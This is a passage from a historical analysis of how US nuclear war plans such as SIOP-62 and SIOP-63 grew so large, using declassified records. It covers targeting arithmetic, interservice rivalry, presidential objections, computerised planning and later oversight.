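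Colley's view makes sense for a planner whose only job is to ensure a target is destroyed, but much less sense for someone using the same calculation to decide how many weapons to buy. If fire raised the chance of sufficient damage from 70 to 90 percent, one weapon would meet a 90 percent requirement that otherwise takes two. But this would apply mainly to cities, factories and other buildings. Fire would do little to a missile in an underground silo, so leaving fire out of the calculation can't explain every weapon aimed at the Soviet nuclear forces.

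Planners also counted a weapon that landed outside the required distance as doing no damage, though it might still wreck part of its target or something else on the list. Burke objected that misses "will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". Atlantic Command's representative on the planning staff asked planners to consider more fully how damage from weapons aimed at neighboring points would overlap, which could have reduced the number of weapons needed.

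McNamara noted that if planners aimed four weapons at one point to make sure that at least one arrived, several would probably arrive, and he thought the resulting fallout could be "fantastic". If each weapon had a 70 percent chance of arriving, an average of 2.8 of the four would arrive. According to Burr, the radiation from SIOP-62 would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' own dosage limits.

### Small changes in the estimates

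The number of weapons also depends on p, which planners had to estimate for weapons that nobody had used in a war. Suppose analysts decide a target is harder than they had thought and reduce the probability of damage in the worked example from 87.5 to 62.5 percent. The overall chance of success falls from 70 to 50 percent, and meeting a 90 percent requirement takes four weapons instead of two.

This is why the revised estimates of Soviet hardness that GAO reported could matter so much. Most of the revisions did not follow from Soviet construction, and GAO did not report whether each one raised or lowered the estimate. Growth in the requirement after an upward revision is not necessarily inflation, because the new estimate may have been more accurate. But since a revision alone can raise the requirement, a rising requirement is poor evidence of a growing threat.

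Smaller adjustments can have a similar effect because planners multiply the estimates together. Suppose a weapon must complete five steps, from launching on command to destroying the target, and has a 98 percent chance of completing each. Its overall chance of success is just over 90 percent, so one weapon meets a 90 percent requirement. If five analysts each choose a slightly more cautious 95 percent, the overall chance falls to 77 percent and meeting the requirement takes two weapons. With 1,000 aimpoints, these five adjustments of three percentage points would add 1,000 weapons.

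Strategic Air Command (SAC) recorded several disputes over such figures during the preparation of SIOP-63. A committee recommended assuming that 2.7 percent of missile warheads would be duds, but SAC's representative wanted 5 percent. Estimates of the typical miss distance for certain bombers ranged from 600 to 3,000 feet, and SAC's representative considered 3,000 the realistic minimum. He also wanted to assume that unknown hazards would destroy one percent of low-flying aircraft for every 100 nautical miles they flew.

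Despite real pressure toward caution, Power did not always choose the most pessimistic numbers. He accepted the 2.7 percent, let each command use its own accuracy figures, dropped the allowance for low-flying aircraft, and halved SIOP-62's rate for losses to unknown defenses. But the plan kept a 5 percent dud rate for bombs, although the committee had recommended 2 percent. SAC's representative wanted to leave out the factor for losses before launch, which would have made American forces look more effective, but Power kept it in.

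### When all the weapons fail together

The formula for n is valid only if the weapons fail independently. A second missile may well work when the first has a faulty engine, but every missile will miss if intelligence analysts have put the target in the wrong valley.

Suppose a single weapon still has a 70 percent chance of success, but there is a 10 percent chance that a shared problem will defeat every weapon sent against the target. The chance that at least one weapon succeeds then cannot exceed 90 percent, however many the planners add.

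| Weapons per aimpoint | Weapons for 1,000 aimpoints | Chance of success if failures are independent | Chance of success with a 10% risk of shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 91% | 86% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 97% | 89% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 99% | 90% |

Doubling the force from 2,000 to 4,000 weapons would have reduced the risk of failure by only about four percentage points, but planners who treated the failures as independent would think it had almost eliminated that risk. Checking the target's location could reduce the risk more than any number of additional weapons. Uncertainty about location was a serious problem in 1960, when the United States did not know where the Soviet Union was deploying its intercontinental missiles.

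Planners could run into the same difficulty with weather. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 22 percent of the SIOP-62 force consisted of aircraft and other systems that could not operate in all weathers. The planners averaged their chance of delivering a weapon in clear daylight with their chance at night in bad weather. Suppose these chances were 90 percent and zero, and the two conditions were equally likely. The average is 45 percent, and the formula gives four aircraft a 91 percent chance of getting at least one weapon to the target. But if all four arrive in the same weather, the true chance is about 50 percent, only slightly better than the 45 percent for one aircraft.

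The Atlantic and Pacific commands thought the weather factor invalid and wanted to drop it. Dropping it would have meant ignoring bad weather, so Power had some reason to call the proposal an attempt to improve the "bookkeeping". A better remedy was to assign weapons that would not all fail for the same reason. The SIOP-62 planners did some of this by combining bombers and missiles from different bases against a target. This protected the plan against a defective type of missile or the loss of one airfield, but not against a mistake about the target.

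Empty bases cause a different kind of error, because damage expectancy can be very high for destroying a runway that the bombers left hours ago. For this reason, Burke objected to striking "empty bases and missile sites" after a Soviet attack, and the army had similar doubts. Kistiakowsky thought five weapons were too many for such a target in a retaliatory strike. One might still be worthwhile, since returning aircraft could use the base again, but the case for four more is hard to see. Later planners aimed 69 warheads at one Moscow defense site.

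### The case for caution

The planners had good reasons to be careful. They could test a missile or a warhead, but not a nuclear war, and bombers from a single surviving Soviet base could destroy several American cities. General Nathan Twining, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in 1959 that prevailing in a general war was so important that any error should be on the safe side. Power likewise thought it better to err on the side of pessimism about American capabilities. The planners also had some evidence that they were not overdoing it. A Defense Atomic Support Agency study found that the SIOP-62 alert force was "meeting but not excessively meeting" the damage standard for industrial targets. But the study compared the damage from single weapons, and the plan often assigned several to one target.

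The possibility of surprise attack was the planners' strongest argument. The State Department's *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*, a paper on the war plan, held that with little warning, the alert force would have to do a high degree of damage on the assumption that the rest of the American force would be lost. If an attack destroyed half the weapons before launch, p in the worked example would fall from 70 to 35 percent, and a 90 percent requirement would take six weapons per aimpoint instead of two.

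The danger of such losses was real, so allowing for them was not inflation in itself. But planners could add this allowance to a high damage standard, cautious estimates of reliability and a method that ignored fire damage, without anyone deciding how much caution was enough in total. Representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained that the SIOP-62 method gave enemy forces a high chance of success and American forces a low one. Both commands relied heavily on the navy, which was competing with SAC, but their complaint fits how the calculation worked. If warning came in time and no weapons were lost before launch, all six weapons in the example would be available, and an average of four would succeed against a target that needed only one.

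## Why did the lists keep growing when presidents and service chiefs objected?

President Eisenhower had the authority to lower the standards that made the war plan so large, or to order a shorter target list. In 1958 he thought the planned attack excessive, and in 1960 it frightened him. Several of his most senior officers also objected. SIOP-62 nevertheless took effect in April 1961 much as its planners had written it.

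### Eisenhower asks what would deter

On 20 November 1958 the National Security Council heard the annual report of its Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which estimated what a nuclear war would do to each side. In that year's scenario the Soviet Union attacked by surprise in 1961, and the United States retaliated against every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. Eisenhower recalled that the armed forces had once thought a far shorter list was enough. According to the National Security Archive's minutes, *Discussion at the 387th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1958), he said that so much damage in the first thirty hours would already have destroyed the Soviet will to fight, and that nobody could then demand "100 per cent pulverization". He wanted planners to look again for the targets whose loss would paralyze the country most efficiently.

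Eisenhower's own instructions had helped put so many cities on the list. The previous year's exercise had concentrated on military targets, but for 1958 he told the subcommittee to work out how to paralyze the Soviet Union immediately. The minutes mention no limit on how many cities that might take. Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy then gave a reason for adding targets: even if American weapons destroyed the cities, the Soviet Union could keep firing from hardened and dispersed missile sites.

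Eisenhower approved a proposal by his national security adviser, Gordon Gray, to compare how well two target systems would deter a Soviet attack. One was mainly military, and the other was an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets. Nobody proposed studying a deliberately small list. Gray was to settle the details with McElroy and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so the Pentagon helped frame a study of its own plans.

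The question changed while Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey's staff carried out the work, known as Study 2009. As the Joint Chiefs of Staff later explained to Kennedy, the staff had to find the minimum number of targets that American forces must be able to destroy to prevail in a general war, and to judge whether the forces this required would also deter one. A force big enough to win will usually be big enough to deter, so this method could show that the proposed force was sufficient for deterrence but not how much smaller a sufficient force might be.

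Hickey's staff recommended the optimum mix, and Eisenhower considered the study at a meeting on 12 February 1960. The only account of the meeting that the National Security Archive had found is in the diary of George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser. Kistiakowsky wrote that prevailing would involve killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese, and in effect totally destroying about 100 cities. He privately found the overkill "appalling". Admiral Burke objected to the overkill, and it troubled Eisenhower too, but the president approved the optimum mix and sent the study to the Joint Chiefs as a basis for planning.

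Nine months later Kistiakowsky reported that Study 2009 had "followed rather closely" SAC's earlier war plans. Eisenhower had wanted an alternative to the existing targeting but received a somewhat smaller version of it, which then became guidance for the next plan.

### The services fight over who will write the list

While Hickey's staff worked, Twining pressed for a single target list and a single war plan. The case for both was strong. A March 1960 analysis found that SAC planned to strike about half of the firmly scheduled targets and the other commanders the rest. All of them were supposed to sort out duplicate targets at worldwide coordination conferences. Gerry Miller, a navy planner who joined the JSTPS at its start, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that officers compared their plans, went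 home, and did little about the overlaps.

The services disagreed about who should write the list and what the plan should contain. The air force wanted SAC's commander to write the list, the navy and marines wanted the Joint Chiefs to do it, and the army leaned toward SAC but with less authority than the air force proposed. The army and navy also wanted limits on nuclear explosions at ground level, while the air force saw no need for more limits. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that Thomas Gates, who had succeeded McElroy, told the president he had already held fifteen meetings with the Chiefs on this "highly emotional subject".

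Gates sided with SAC, partly because its computers impressed him, and on 11 August 1960 Burke spent two hours trying to change Eisenhower's mind. Burke's own notes, in the Office of the Historian's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, naturally favor his side, but they also record the president's answers. Eisenhower thought the dispute was only about procedure, since everyone agreed on having one plan and the Joint Chiefs could check it. Burke replied that SAC would produce "completely different target lists" from those the Joint Staff would write. He added that if the Chiefs' organization could not write the plan, it would have great difficulty checking one, especially in a hurry. He suspected that Gates expected a short list and would not get one.

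Eisenhower decided on a trial in which SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, would lead a joint staff and deliver a target list and a plan by about the start of December. The services could then analyze and correct them. Twining warned that the navy would wreck the arrangement unless the decision was irrevocable. But Burke told Gates that the navy would support the decision even though he disagreed with it completely, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*. He then sent about forty officers to Omaha. Miller thought SAC had expected five or six.

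### An inspection, an approval and a series of protests

Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, inspected the unfinished plan in Omaha from 3 to 5 November 1960. Power cooperated only because Kistiakowsky carried a letter from Eisenhower that gave him almost the authority of the Secretary of Defense. Kistiakowsky concluded that the damage criteria and procedures might lead to overkill and "unjustified additional 'force requirements'". He thought the alert force alone would do so much damage in a preemptive attack that he questioned the need to send the rest. Yet he advised Eisenhower to let the plan take effect and revise the guidance for the next one.

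Kistiakowsky briefed the president on 25 November. Later that day Captain Aurand, Eisenhower's naval aide, told Burke how the president had reacted, in a conversation transcribed in the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting Between Burke and Aurand* (1960). Aurand said the plan had frightened "the devil out of" Eisenhower, who wanted to get it "right down to the deterrence". Power had assured Kistiakowsky that nobody would ever use the plan to justify more forces, but Eisenhower didn't believe it. He said the plan called for more forces, and if Power believed in the plan, he ought to ask for them.

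Eisenhower also suggested shrinking the attack. Each target would get one strike instead of ten, satellites and other reconnaissance would find what had survived, and Polaris submarines would attack those targets. If each weapon has a 70 percent chance of success, sending a second one only where the first has failed takes about 1,300 weapons for 1,000 aimpoints and does as much damage as sending two to each, which takes 2,000. The idea depended on reconnaissance and communications working during a nuclear war, and on being able to wait while surviving Soviet bombers took off. Aurand and Burke both had reasons to like a plan built around Polaris, so they may have exaggerated the president's enthusiasm, but the dislike of overkill they recorded matches what he had said two years earlier.

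The formal protests came after Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved SIOP-62 on 2 December. By the end of the month Burke had written that the plan would cause more casualties than seemed necessary, and had asked for a study of worldwide contamination. On 17 January 1961 General Decker of the army asked for more precise objectives. The next day Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, compared the damage the plan required with what one small bomb had done to Hiroshima, and wrote that it showed "the extremes to which we have gone". He warned that with some 3,400 weapons in the plan, "our weapons can be a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy". Vice Admiral Fitzhugh Lee, acting head of the Atlantic Command, asked the Chiefs to define the attack's essential task, because the full force would do more than the stated objectives required.

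General David Shoup, the commandant of the marines, had the more basic complaint that the plan would attack China even if China was not fighting. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives one estimate in which the dead would also include 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles. The writer Fred Kaplan, who interviewed participants, reports that Shoup asked Power whether the plan had an option for leaving China out in that case. Power replied that he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup put his objection in writing in February.

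None of this delayed the plan. Eisenhower sent Kistiakowsky's report to Gates, who passed it to the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, his last day in office. The air force's first reply, in March, mainly disputed a statistical comparison that the Joint Staff considered minor. The JSTPS completed its response in June, two months after SIOP-62 took effect. In September the new administration sent the Chiefs another critique, the White House's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). Rosenberg, in the Naval Historical Center volume, found no sign that it influenced the guidance for the next plan.

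### Why the objections had so little effect

Miller's blunt answer to critics like Kistiakowsky was that they should get the president to change the guidance if they thought the plan was overkill. This was fair, since Kistiakowsky himself had found that the planners were following their directives. But it was hard to say who had chosen such a heavy attack. Kistiakowsky attributed 80 percent of the overkill to the Chiefs' order to give Soviet nuclear forces top priority and damage them heavily. Burke answered that Gates had left the Chiefs no real choice about signing the order. The order was based on Study 2009, which Eisenhower had approved, and Hickey's staff had taken much of that study from SAC.

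The guidance was also loose enough for informed people to disagree about what it put first. Kistiakowsky thought it was nuclear forces, while Miller, speaking 26 years later, was certain it was cities. According to the National Security Archive, the final version ranked nothing, because the Chiefs had dropped the priorities in an earlier draft. Miller's memory is probably wrong, but the text evidently did little to settle the matter. Rewording the guidance could also backfire. Miller recalled that when Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger issued new guidance in 1974, probably expecting a shorter list, the list grew sharply.

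Shoup's protest points to a different failure. The published text of NSC 5904/1, the 1959 statement of war aims, called for force against "selected targets" in the Soviet Union, and against China and other communist countries only "as necessary". The planners put all these countries on one list. In this case the president's policy did contain a restraint, but the plan left it out. Tighter wording would have helped only if somebody had checked the plan against it.

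SAC, the command that would use most of the weapons, also had the most influence over the list. Power's staff built on SAC's earlier plans, and SAC's analysts were the first to process new photographs of the Soviet Union, so their estimates came out first. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy at the JSTPS from 1961 to 1963, said in an interview quoted by Burr that overkill "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine* (Wyrick, 2016), an air force officer's thesis, attributes SIOP-62 to SAC's isolation from critics and competitors. This slightly overstates SAC's isolation in the autumn of 1960, when dozens of naval officers worked on the plan and a committee of all the services agreed on the reliability figures. These outsiders could argue about the figures, but they worked with SAC's methods and much of SAC's material.

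The air force also found a way to keep the question of need out of the discussion. Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalls devising it as an air force colonel. SIOP-62 was a capabilities plan, so the air force would present it purely as the best use of the weapons available and treat whether the attack did too much or too little damage as a separate issue. Before the December meeting, Power invited the senior navy and army officers on the staff to suggest changes to the assignment of weapons to aimpoints, and he accepted all their suggestions, including five from the navy. He could then tell Gates that the services disagreed about the effects of the attack but that nobody disputed the plan itself, and Gates ended the debate.

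Kent was proud of this, with some reason, because the country needed one plan and nobody could prove how a nuclear war would go. But the plan had a deadline and someone in charge, while the separate discussion of how much was enough had neither. Meanwhile, the attack could grow with the supply of weapons. In October 1960 the alert force had 1,459 weapons for 654 aimpoints. By late April 1961, as SAC prepared to keep half its bombers on alert, the force had 1,706 weapons for 725 aimpoints. Miller described planners doing the same with cities. When they had covered the first hundred and received more weapons, they went on to the next two hundred.

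Rosenberg names better intelligence as one source of growth, and it lengthened the list much more readily than it shortened it. Planners cut more than 80,000 potential targets to the 3,729 installations in SIOP-62, but they had no reason to send fewer weapons when the threat proved smaller than expected. In the summer of 1961, officials learned that the Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental weapons than they had feared, yet the next plan, SIOP-63, used slightly more American weapons than SIOP-62.

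Secrecy kept away people who might have asked for cuts. The planners created a special classification for the SIOP, Extremely Sensitive Information. They had obvious reasons to hide the plan from the Soviet Union, but Miller doubted that even Eisenhower ever saw it in detail. Aurand believed that Kistiakowsky's briefing was the first time the president had heard about the plan from someone he trusted to judge it. Eisenhower told Aurand, in dismay, that there were 483 targets, but the finished plan had 1,060 aimpoints. The 483 may have been a count of something else, in which case it gave the president little idea of the plan's size.

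The Chiefs had very little time to review the plan. They had received briefings since October, but they and the regional commanders had only late November and the beginning of December to study the plan itself. Kent says that Gates wanted approval on the day of the meeting. Burke pointed out that nobody had formally submitted the plan to the Joint Chiefs, so Gates submitted it that afternoon and gave them until nine the next morning. He told them that if even one chief approved, he would side with that chief. All of them voted in favor. Kent misremembers the date of the meeting, which he puts on 18 December and the documents put on the 1st and 2nd, but the records confirm the hurry. The Chiefs could accept or reject the plan in one night but couldn't produce a different one, a problem Burke had predicted in August.

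Finally, the planners said that the attack would work properly only as a whole. The first weapons would destroy air defenses and open corridors for later bombers, so removing one group of targets could endanger aircraft flying to others. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that he could withhold strikes on Eastern Europe, except those against defenses, or rule out direct attacks on cities. But they warned that most of the withheld weapons might not survive to be used later, and that a partial attack carried "grave risks". These technical problems were real, but they also meant that anyone who wanted to take China off the list had to argue for weakening the attack on the Soviet Union.

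### Other explanations for the long list

The growth of Soviet forces accounts for much of the increase in military targets during the 1950s, but it explains less about SIOP-62 than one might expect. The alert force's targets in October 1960 were mostly bomber bases, headquarters, nuclear depots and air defenses. They included no missile bases, which nobody in Washington could yet locate. SAC's own estimates also exaggerated the threat. Miller remembered a 1961 war game in which three Polaris submarines faced SAC's version of the Soviet navy, which included about 1,000 fishing trawlers, many equipped to hunt submarines. He was a navy man complaining about SAC, but intelligence from that summer confirmed that SAC had exaggerated the missile threat. A larger Soviet bomber force also would not have settled the critics' main questions, which were how hard to hit each target and why anyone should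 bomb an empty base.

Planners also worried that American bombers might not survive a surprise attack or get through Soviet defenses. The danger of losses over Soviet territory raised the number of weapons per target, but only 25 of the 1,060 aimpoints were purely defensive sites. Losses on the ground explain even less of the total, because SIOP-62 contained no specific factor for them. The risk of surprise attack was a good reason to want a large alert force, but it did little to justify the full attack, which required at least fourteen hours' warning.

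The uncertainty was real, and the critics did not always use it to argue for fewer weapons. Kent recalls the army and navy saying that SAC was too optimistic about how many bombers would escape destruction on the ground and reach their targets. If planners had accepted this and kept the same damage standards, they would have needed more weapons. The same critics thought SAC overestimated the hardness of Soviet industry, which would mean fewer were needed. Uncertainty explains why estimates of the weapons needed could vary widely, but Twining's rule that any error should be on the safe side better explains why planners so often settled near the top of the range.

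Eisenhower's own beliefs explain much of the growth. Rosenberg argues that he thought a more terrible threat deterred the Soviet Union better, and did not want Moscow to doubt it. In 1954 he had told the council that nuclear war meant using "a force so terrible that one simply could not be meticulous". He also had a domestic reason to avoid limits, because Democrats were accusing him of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Both reasons help explain why he left the guidance loose for seven years and approved a study whose consequences disturbed him. By the time he wanted to cut the plan down to what deterrence required, he had less than two months left in office.

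The army and navy were losing the fight over budgets. Kent puts the air force's share of defense spending in 1959 at close to half. Miller admitted that the navy had scrambled for a nuclear role because that was where the money was. Rivalry probably explains much of the bitterness of the dispute, and Burke's determination to keep control of Polaris. It can't explain the substance of the criticism, because Kistiakowsky had no service to protect and reached many of the same conclusions. He didn't reliably side with the navy, either. Aurand complained to Burke that the air force had convinced Kistiakowsky of its low cost estimates for the Minuteman missile.

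If Burke had won in August 1960 and the Joint Staff had written the list, it might well have included limits on fallout and assigned fewer weapons to empty bases. But it probably wouldn't have been much shorter. The Joint Staff would have started from the same study, with the same instruction to prevail, and the army's request for 151,000 weapons suggests that SAC was not the only organization that could produce a very large requirement. Eisenhower's approval of Study 2009 in February probably affected the size of the plan more than his choice of who would write it.

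## What did computers change in nuclear target planning?

When Gates assigned SAC to write the target list in August 1960, one argument for choosing SAC was that it had the computers. American planners used computers for the rest of the Cold War and beyond, and their experience is the most direct evidence of what automation does to a nuclear target list.

Target lists had begun to grow before machines gave planners much help. Clinard's *Developments in Air Targeting*, an article from about 1959 in the CIA's professional journal, reports that the *Bombing Encyclopedia*, the Air Force Directorate of Targets' list of every target analysts had identified, had grown from some 2,000 entries in 1946 to more than 78,000. Analysts maintained overlapping lists by hand and spent much of their time checking and rearranging the same facts for different publications. The directorate therefore put the facts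 about each target on a standard form and copied the forms onto magnetic tape so that IBM machines could sort them.

Clinard attributed the growth to more destructive bombs, which he thought required targeters to cover places they had previously left out. An entry in the encyclopedia did not mean that anyone planned to bomb the place. Automation removed clerical work that might have discouraged analysts from adding still more entries. But the Target Data Inventory, the shorter compilation behind the war plans, had over 14,000 entries in about 1959 and some 12,000 in the early 1960s. The two counts may not cover the same countries, but they provide no evidence that automation caused another surge in growth.

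### An argument for giving SAC the list

In June 1960, according to the National Security Archive, the Air Force argued that whoever kept the national target list "must have immediately available electronic computing machines of considerable capacity". SAC had such machines, so this requirement favored it. The draft decision in Gates, *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*, written the day before the August meeting with Eisenhower, said that the Joint Staff was "not organized, manned or equipped" to maintain the list and that SAC's commander could do it. Burke's notes of the meeting, published by the Office of the Historian, record the deputy secretary of defense saying that SAC had "this great capability".

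Computers were only part of the reason for putting a joint planning staff in Omaha under the commander of Strategic Air Command (SAC). A year earlier, Twining had wanted SAC to write the plan because it operated most of the strategic forces. Kent recalls recommending this arrangement because it would let the Air Force get a single plan without a fight over who commanded the navy's Polaris submarines. Still, an official history that SAC prepared in 1977 lists its expertise and "computer abilities" as the advantages of putting the staff there.

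The Air Staff in Washington also had computers. It shared large IBM machines, and the Directorate of Targets used a program that could estimate blast damage to some 9,000 targets and casualties in 40,000 geographic areas. Computer time was scarce, and a planning staff would also have needed programmers, so moving the work to the Joint Staff would have taken money and probably a year or two. SAC's lead in equipment was temporary, but its commander directed the planning until 1992.

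### What the machines did in Omaha

The National Security Archive quotes a finding that SAC used computers for "less than 5% of the targeting function". SAC's staff handled most of the data manually. Rear Admiral Paul Blackburn, who worked for Burke, had SAC's use of computers investigated and sent Burke the finding on 26 October, eleven weeks after the August meeting. Burke's notes on that meeting don't record anyone asking how much of the targeting the computers did, though he admitted that he had probably forgotten most of the comments.

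The navy had lost the argument in August and wanted to show that SAC had oversold itself. It is also unclear whether the 5 percent referred to hours, tasks or something else, and even a small share of the work can be essential. But Kistiakowsky, who visited Omaha about a week later, came to a similar view. He found that the staff worked out two very important parts of the plan by machine and then redid them by judgment, so the calculations were "in effect not used".

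SAC had been giving ALFA points to military installations and control centers, and BRAVO points to cities and industry. The new plan needed both kinds of target on one list, but the two scales were incompatible, so the planners combined them into a third, called OMEGA, which was meant to rank all the targets. Burke called the result "an arbitrary judgment" with "no real mathematical validity". How many factories are worth one airfield depends on what a war is supposed to achieve. The Joint Chiefs had dropped the order of priorities from their guidance, and the conversion into OMEGA points supplied one without their having to agree on it. Burke thought the points had largely determined the list, but Kistiakowsky considered them of very secondary importance, so it is hard to know how much difference they made.

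Blackburn's memorandum also identified "fixed factors" that the staff had entered into the computers. These included an average yield of 3.8 megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The planners also assumed that every weapon would explode at ground level, which produces the most fallout.

The 3.8-megaton figure may have reduced the apparent need for weapons rather than inflated it. The weapons in the finished plan averaged about 2.4 megatons, and a 3.8-megaton weapon damages an area about a third larger. If the staff used the higher figure to estimate blast damage, each weapon would have looked more effective than it was, and the plan would have seemed to need fewer of them. The same figure would have exaggerated the fallout. However, the planners may have changed the mix of weapons after October, which would make the comparison meaningless.

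The planners changed their assumption about ground bursts. The Joint Chiefs had limited the fallout that friendly and neutral countries could receive. The staff kept SIOP-62 within those limits by switching many weapons to air bursts, according to Strategic Air Command's history of the next plan, SIOP-63. According to Burke, they also adjusted the size of the weapons and the means of delivery to reduce the fallout. A written limit from outside the staff could therefore override an assumption that the planners had built into their calculations.

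### Who could challenge the calculations

Even the fallout limit depended on how the staff did the calculation. SIOP-62 assigned about three weapons to each aimpoint because the planners expected some to fail. When they calculated fallout, however, they assumed that only the largest weapon at each aimpoint would explode. Assuming failures was cautious when estimating damage to the enemy, but it could understate the danger to everyone else.

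The guidance for SIOP-63 required planners to add up the fallout from each weapon. The planners lowered yields, raised the height of the explosions and considered withholding some strikes, but doses at some monitoring points still exceeded the limits. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan anyway in June 1962. They told the planners to keep looking for ways to comply and had the Joint Staff re-examine the limits.

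Officers could dispute a 90 percent damage requirement just from reading the guidance. They had to know how the staff did its calculations to find the single-weapon assumption, and had to repeat those calculations to show how much it mattered. The navy tried something similar in 1961 with its own simulation of SIOP-62. General Power rejected the conclusions because he considered the navy's assumptions unrealistic. He also complained that civilian organizations had taken part and might have compromised the war plan. He stopped his own staff's manual war games, had the material from them destroyed, and asked the Joint Chiefs to make other commands stop games that involved SAC's forces.

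The navy was confident that nothing had leaked. The Joint Chiefs settled the matter by banning civilian contractors from war games of current plans, and assigned games of joint war plans to Power and the military commanders. Commanders could still test the parts of a plan that directly concerned them. There was a real secret to protect, but the ruling also excluded the civilian analysts who might have been best able to check SAC's methods. Only a year earlier, Kistiakowsky had recommended bringing in outside experts to improve the programming.

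Computer models can also make assumptions easier to question. Johnson's *Developments in Air Targeting* describes how Air Force analysts reran a problem with different inputs to find out which ones changed the answer. One officer used to interrupt arguments about data by saying, "You don't like our figure? Give me one of yours; I'll use it." A rerun could end a dispute that might have lasted weeks on paper, sometimes by showing that the disputed number made little difference. But only someone with access to the model could rerun it, so the other services found it harder to challenge an assumption inside SAC's calculations than one in a document they could read.

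### More computing and longer planning

By SIOP-63, computers were doing more of the planning work. They grouped neighboring installations into "target islands", found the smallest number of aimpoints that would meet the damage criteria, and resolved conflicts in the timing of strikes. Minimizing aimpoints can reduce the number of weapons needed. But the installations and damage criteria were inputs to the program, so its results could not show whether either was excessive.

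Planning took longer over time. The staff had four months to write SIOP-62 and took about eight to write SIOP-63. By 1973, according to Strategic Air Command, planners had to start 15 to 18 months before a revision took effect, partly because they needed computer time to run and check the calculations. The staff had also grown, from 186 positions in 1961 to 326 people. In 1974 the staff extended an existing plan instead of writing a full revision, to save working hours and computer time for the next full revision.

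These periods don't all measure the same thing. SIOP-62 took between seven and eight months and SIOP-63 took nine, counting from the guidance or the founding of the staff to the day the plan took effect. Even measured that way, planning time had roughly doubled by the 1970s, apparently mainly because presidents and defense secretaries wanted more choices. An aircraft that had one target in a simple plan might need a different target under each of several attack options, and planners had to work out each flight. SIOP-63 offered as many as 4,000 courses of action. The first plan had also been rushed, and everyone expected to improve on it, so some of the extra time went into doing the work properly.

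By 1991 the models were much better suited to limiting the force of an attack, because the model that placed the aimpoints searched for the lowest sufficient yield instead of relying on an average. A second model, of the "consequences of execution", estimated the damage from each attack option but left out targets that could move, such as mobile missiles, which were among the hardest to hit. Its estimates went into the briefings that GAO described, so the officials reviewing the plan depended on a model that did not cover all of it.

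A new plan still took about 18 months. Staff could make small changes in the meantime, but officials told GAO that a major change to a plan already in force might make it "unworkable". So if a president ordered a shorter list, much of the reduction would have to wait for the next plan. Computers made the long target base of the mid-1980s manageable, but the causes Walker named, such as Soviet growth and better intelligence, explain its length more directly.

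### The "living SIOP"

The slow planning cycle became a serious problem when the Cold War ended. Kristensen (1998) uses declassified military documents to describe the sequence in *Nuclear Futures*, a study for the British American Security Information Council, a pro-disarmament research group. The military rushed SIOP-93 into effect four months early, in June 1992. That same month, Presidents Bush and Yeltsin agreed on further cuts, which meant rewriting the guidance again. SIOP-94 then took nearly 17 months to prepare, even though it had far fewer targets than the plans of the 1980s.

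In December 1992 STRATCOM gave ten people the job of designing a faster system. They proposed a "living SIOP" that planners would update continuously as guidance, forces and targets changed. STRATCOM put the idea into practice on 1 April 1994 and began modernizing the software and equipment behind it, with completion expected in 2003. A complete overhaul of the plan was to take six months. Air Force researchers hoped to revise limited options in under half an hour.

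Most of the reduction in the target list came before planning got faster, so faster planning can't explain it. General Lee Butler, who led SAC and then STRATCOM, said that a review begun in 1989 eventually cut the targets in the SIOP from 10,000 to around 2,000. Planners made those cuts with the old system, after the guidance changed and the Soviet alliance collapsed.

There is also little sign that the new system made the list longer again. McKinzie and colleagues put the target base at about 2,500 installations in 2001, not far above Butler's figure, though the two may have been counted differently. But the targets did spread to more countries. Kristensen quotes a description of the new target base as "fewer but more widespread targets". A March 1992 planning study had found that important target-data systems "currently have no capability south of the equator", and it recommended giving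 them global reach by the late 1990s. The modernized system would let planners routinely process targets in Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

The decision to plan for targets beyond Russia and China came before the software. In January 1991, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney told the military to plan for nuclear operations against countries capable of developing weapons of mass destruction. Butler, too, wanted STRATCOM to move "firmly" into countering the spread of such weapons, and software that could quickly plan a small attack on a new country made that role more practical.

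The National Academy of Sciences recommended quick, adaptable planning to replace the rigid plans of the Cold War. Kristensen objected that this kind of planning made nuclear weapons look acceptable for a wider range of uses, including against countries that had only chemical or biological weapons. Both could be right, and flexible planning can also hold down the demand for weapons, because a commander who can quickly redirect a warhead doesn't need a separate one for every possible war.

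Computerized planning makes the length of the target list a less useful measure. STRATCOM prepared some responses against generic targets, without naming an enemy in advance, and one research program aimed to let planners retarget weapons against as many as 1,000 mobile targets a day. With a system like that, planners could target a place within hours even if it had never been on the list that officials reviewed.

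## Which forms of oversight reduced the lists, and which did not?

After Eisenhower tried and failed to control nuclear requirements in 1960, other presidents, defense secretaries and commanders tried too. Some could limit what the country bought, others could rewrite the guidance, and a few could review the target list line by line. Their results differed mainly because requirements kept growing in whatever part of the process they left alone.

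### Limits on production and missiles

Before 1961 the Joint Chiefs sent their requirements for nuclear weapons through a liaison committee to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made them. McNamara's office then took over stating the requirement. Rosenberg, in the Naval Historical Center volume, credits this change with preventing the doubling of the stockpile that the Chiefs' figures would have required. The stockpile still grew by about 40 percent after 1961 before leveling off at about 32,500 weapons.

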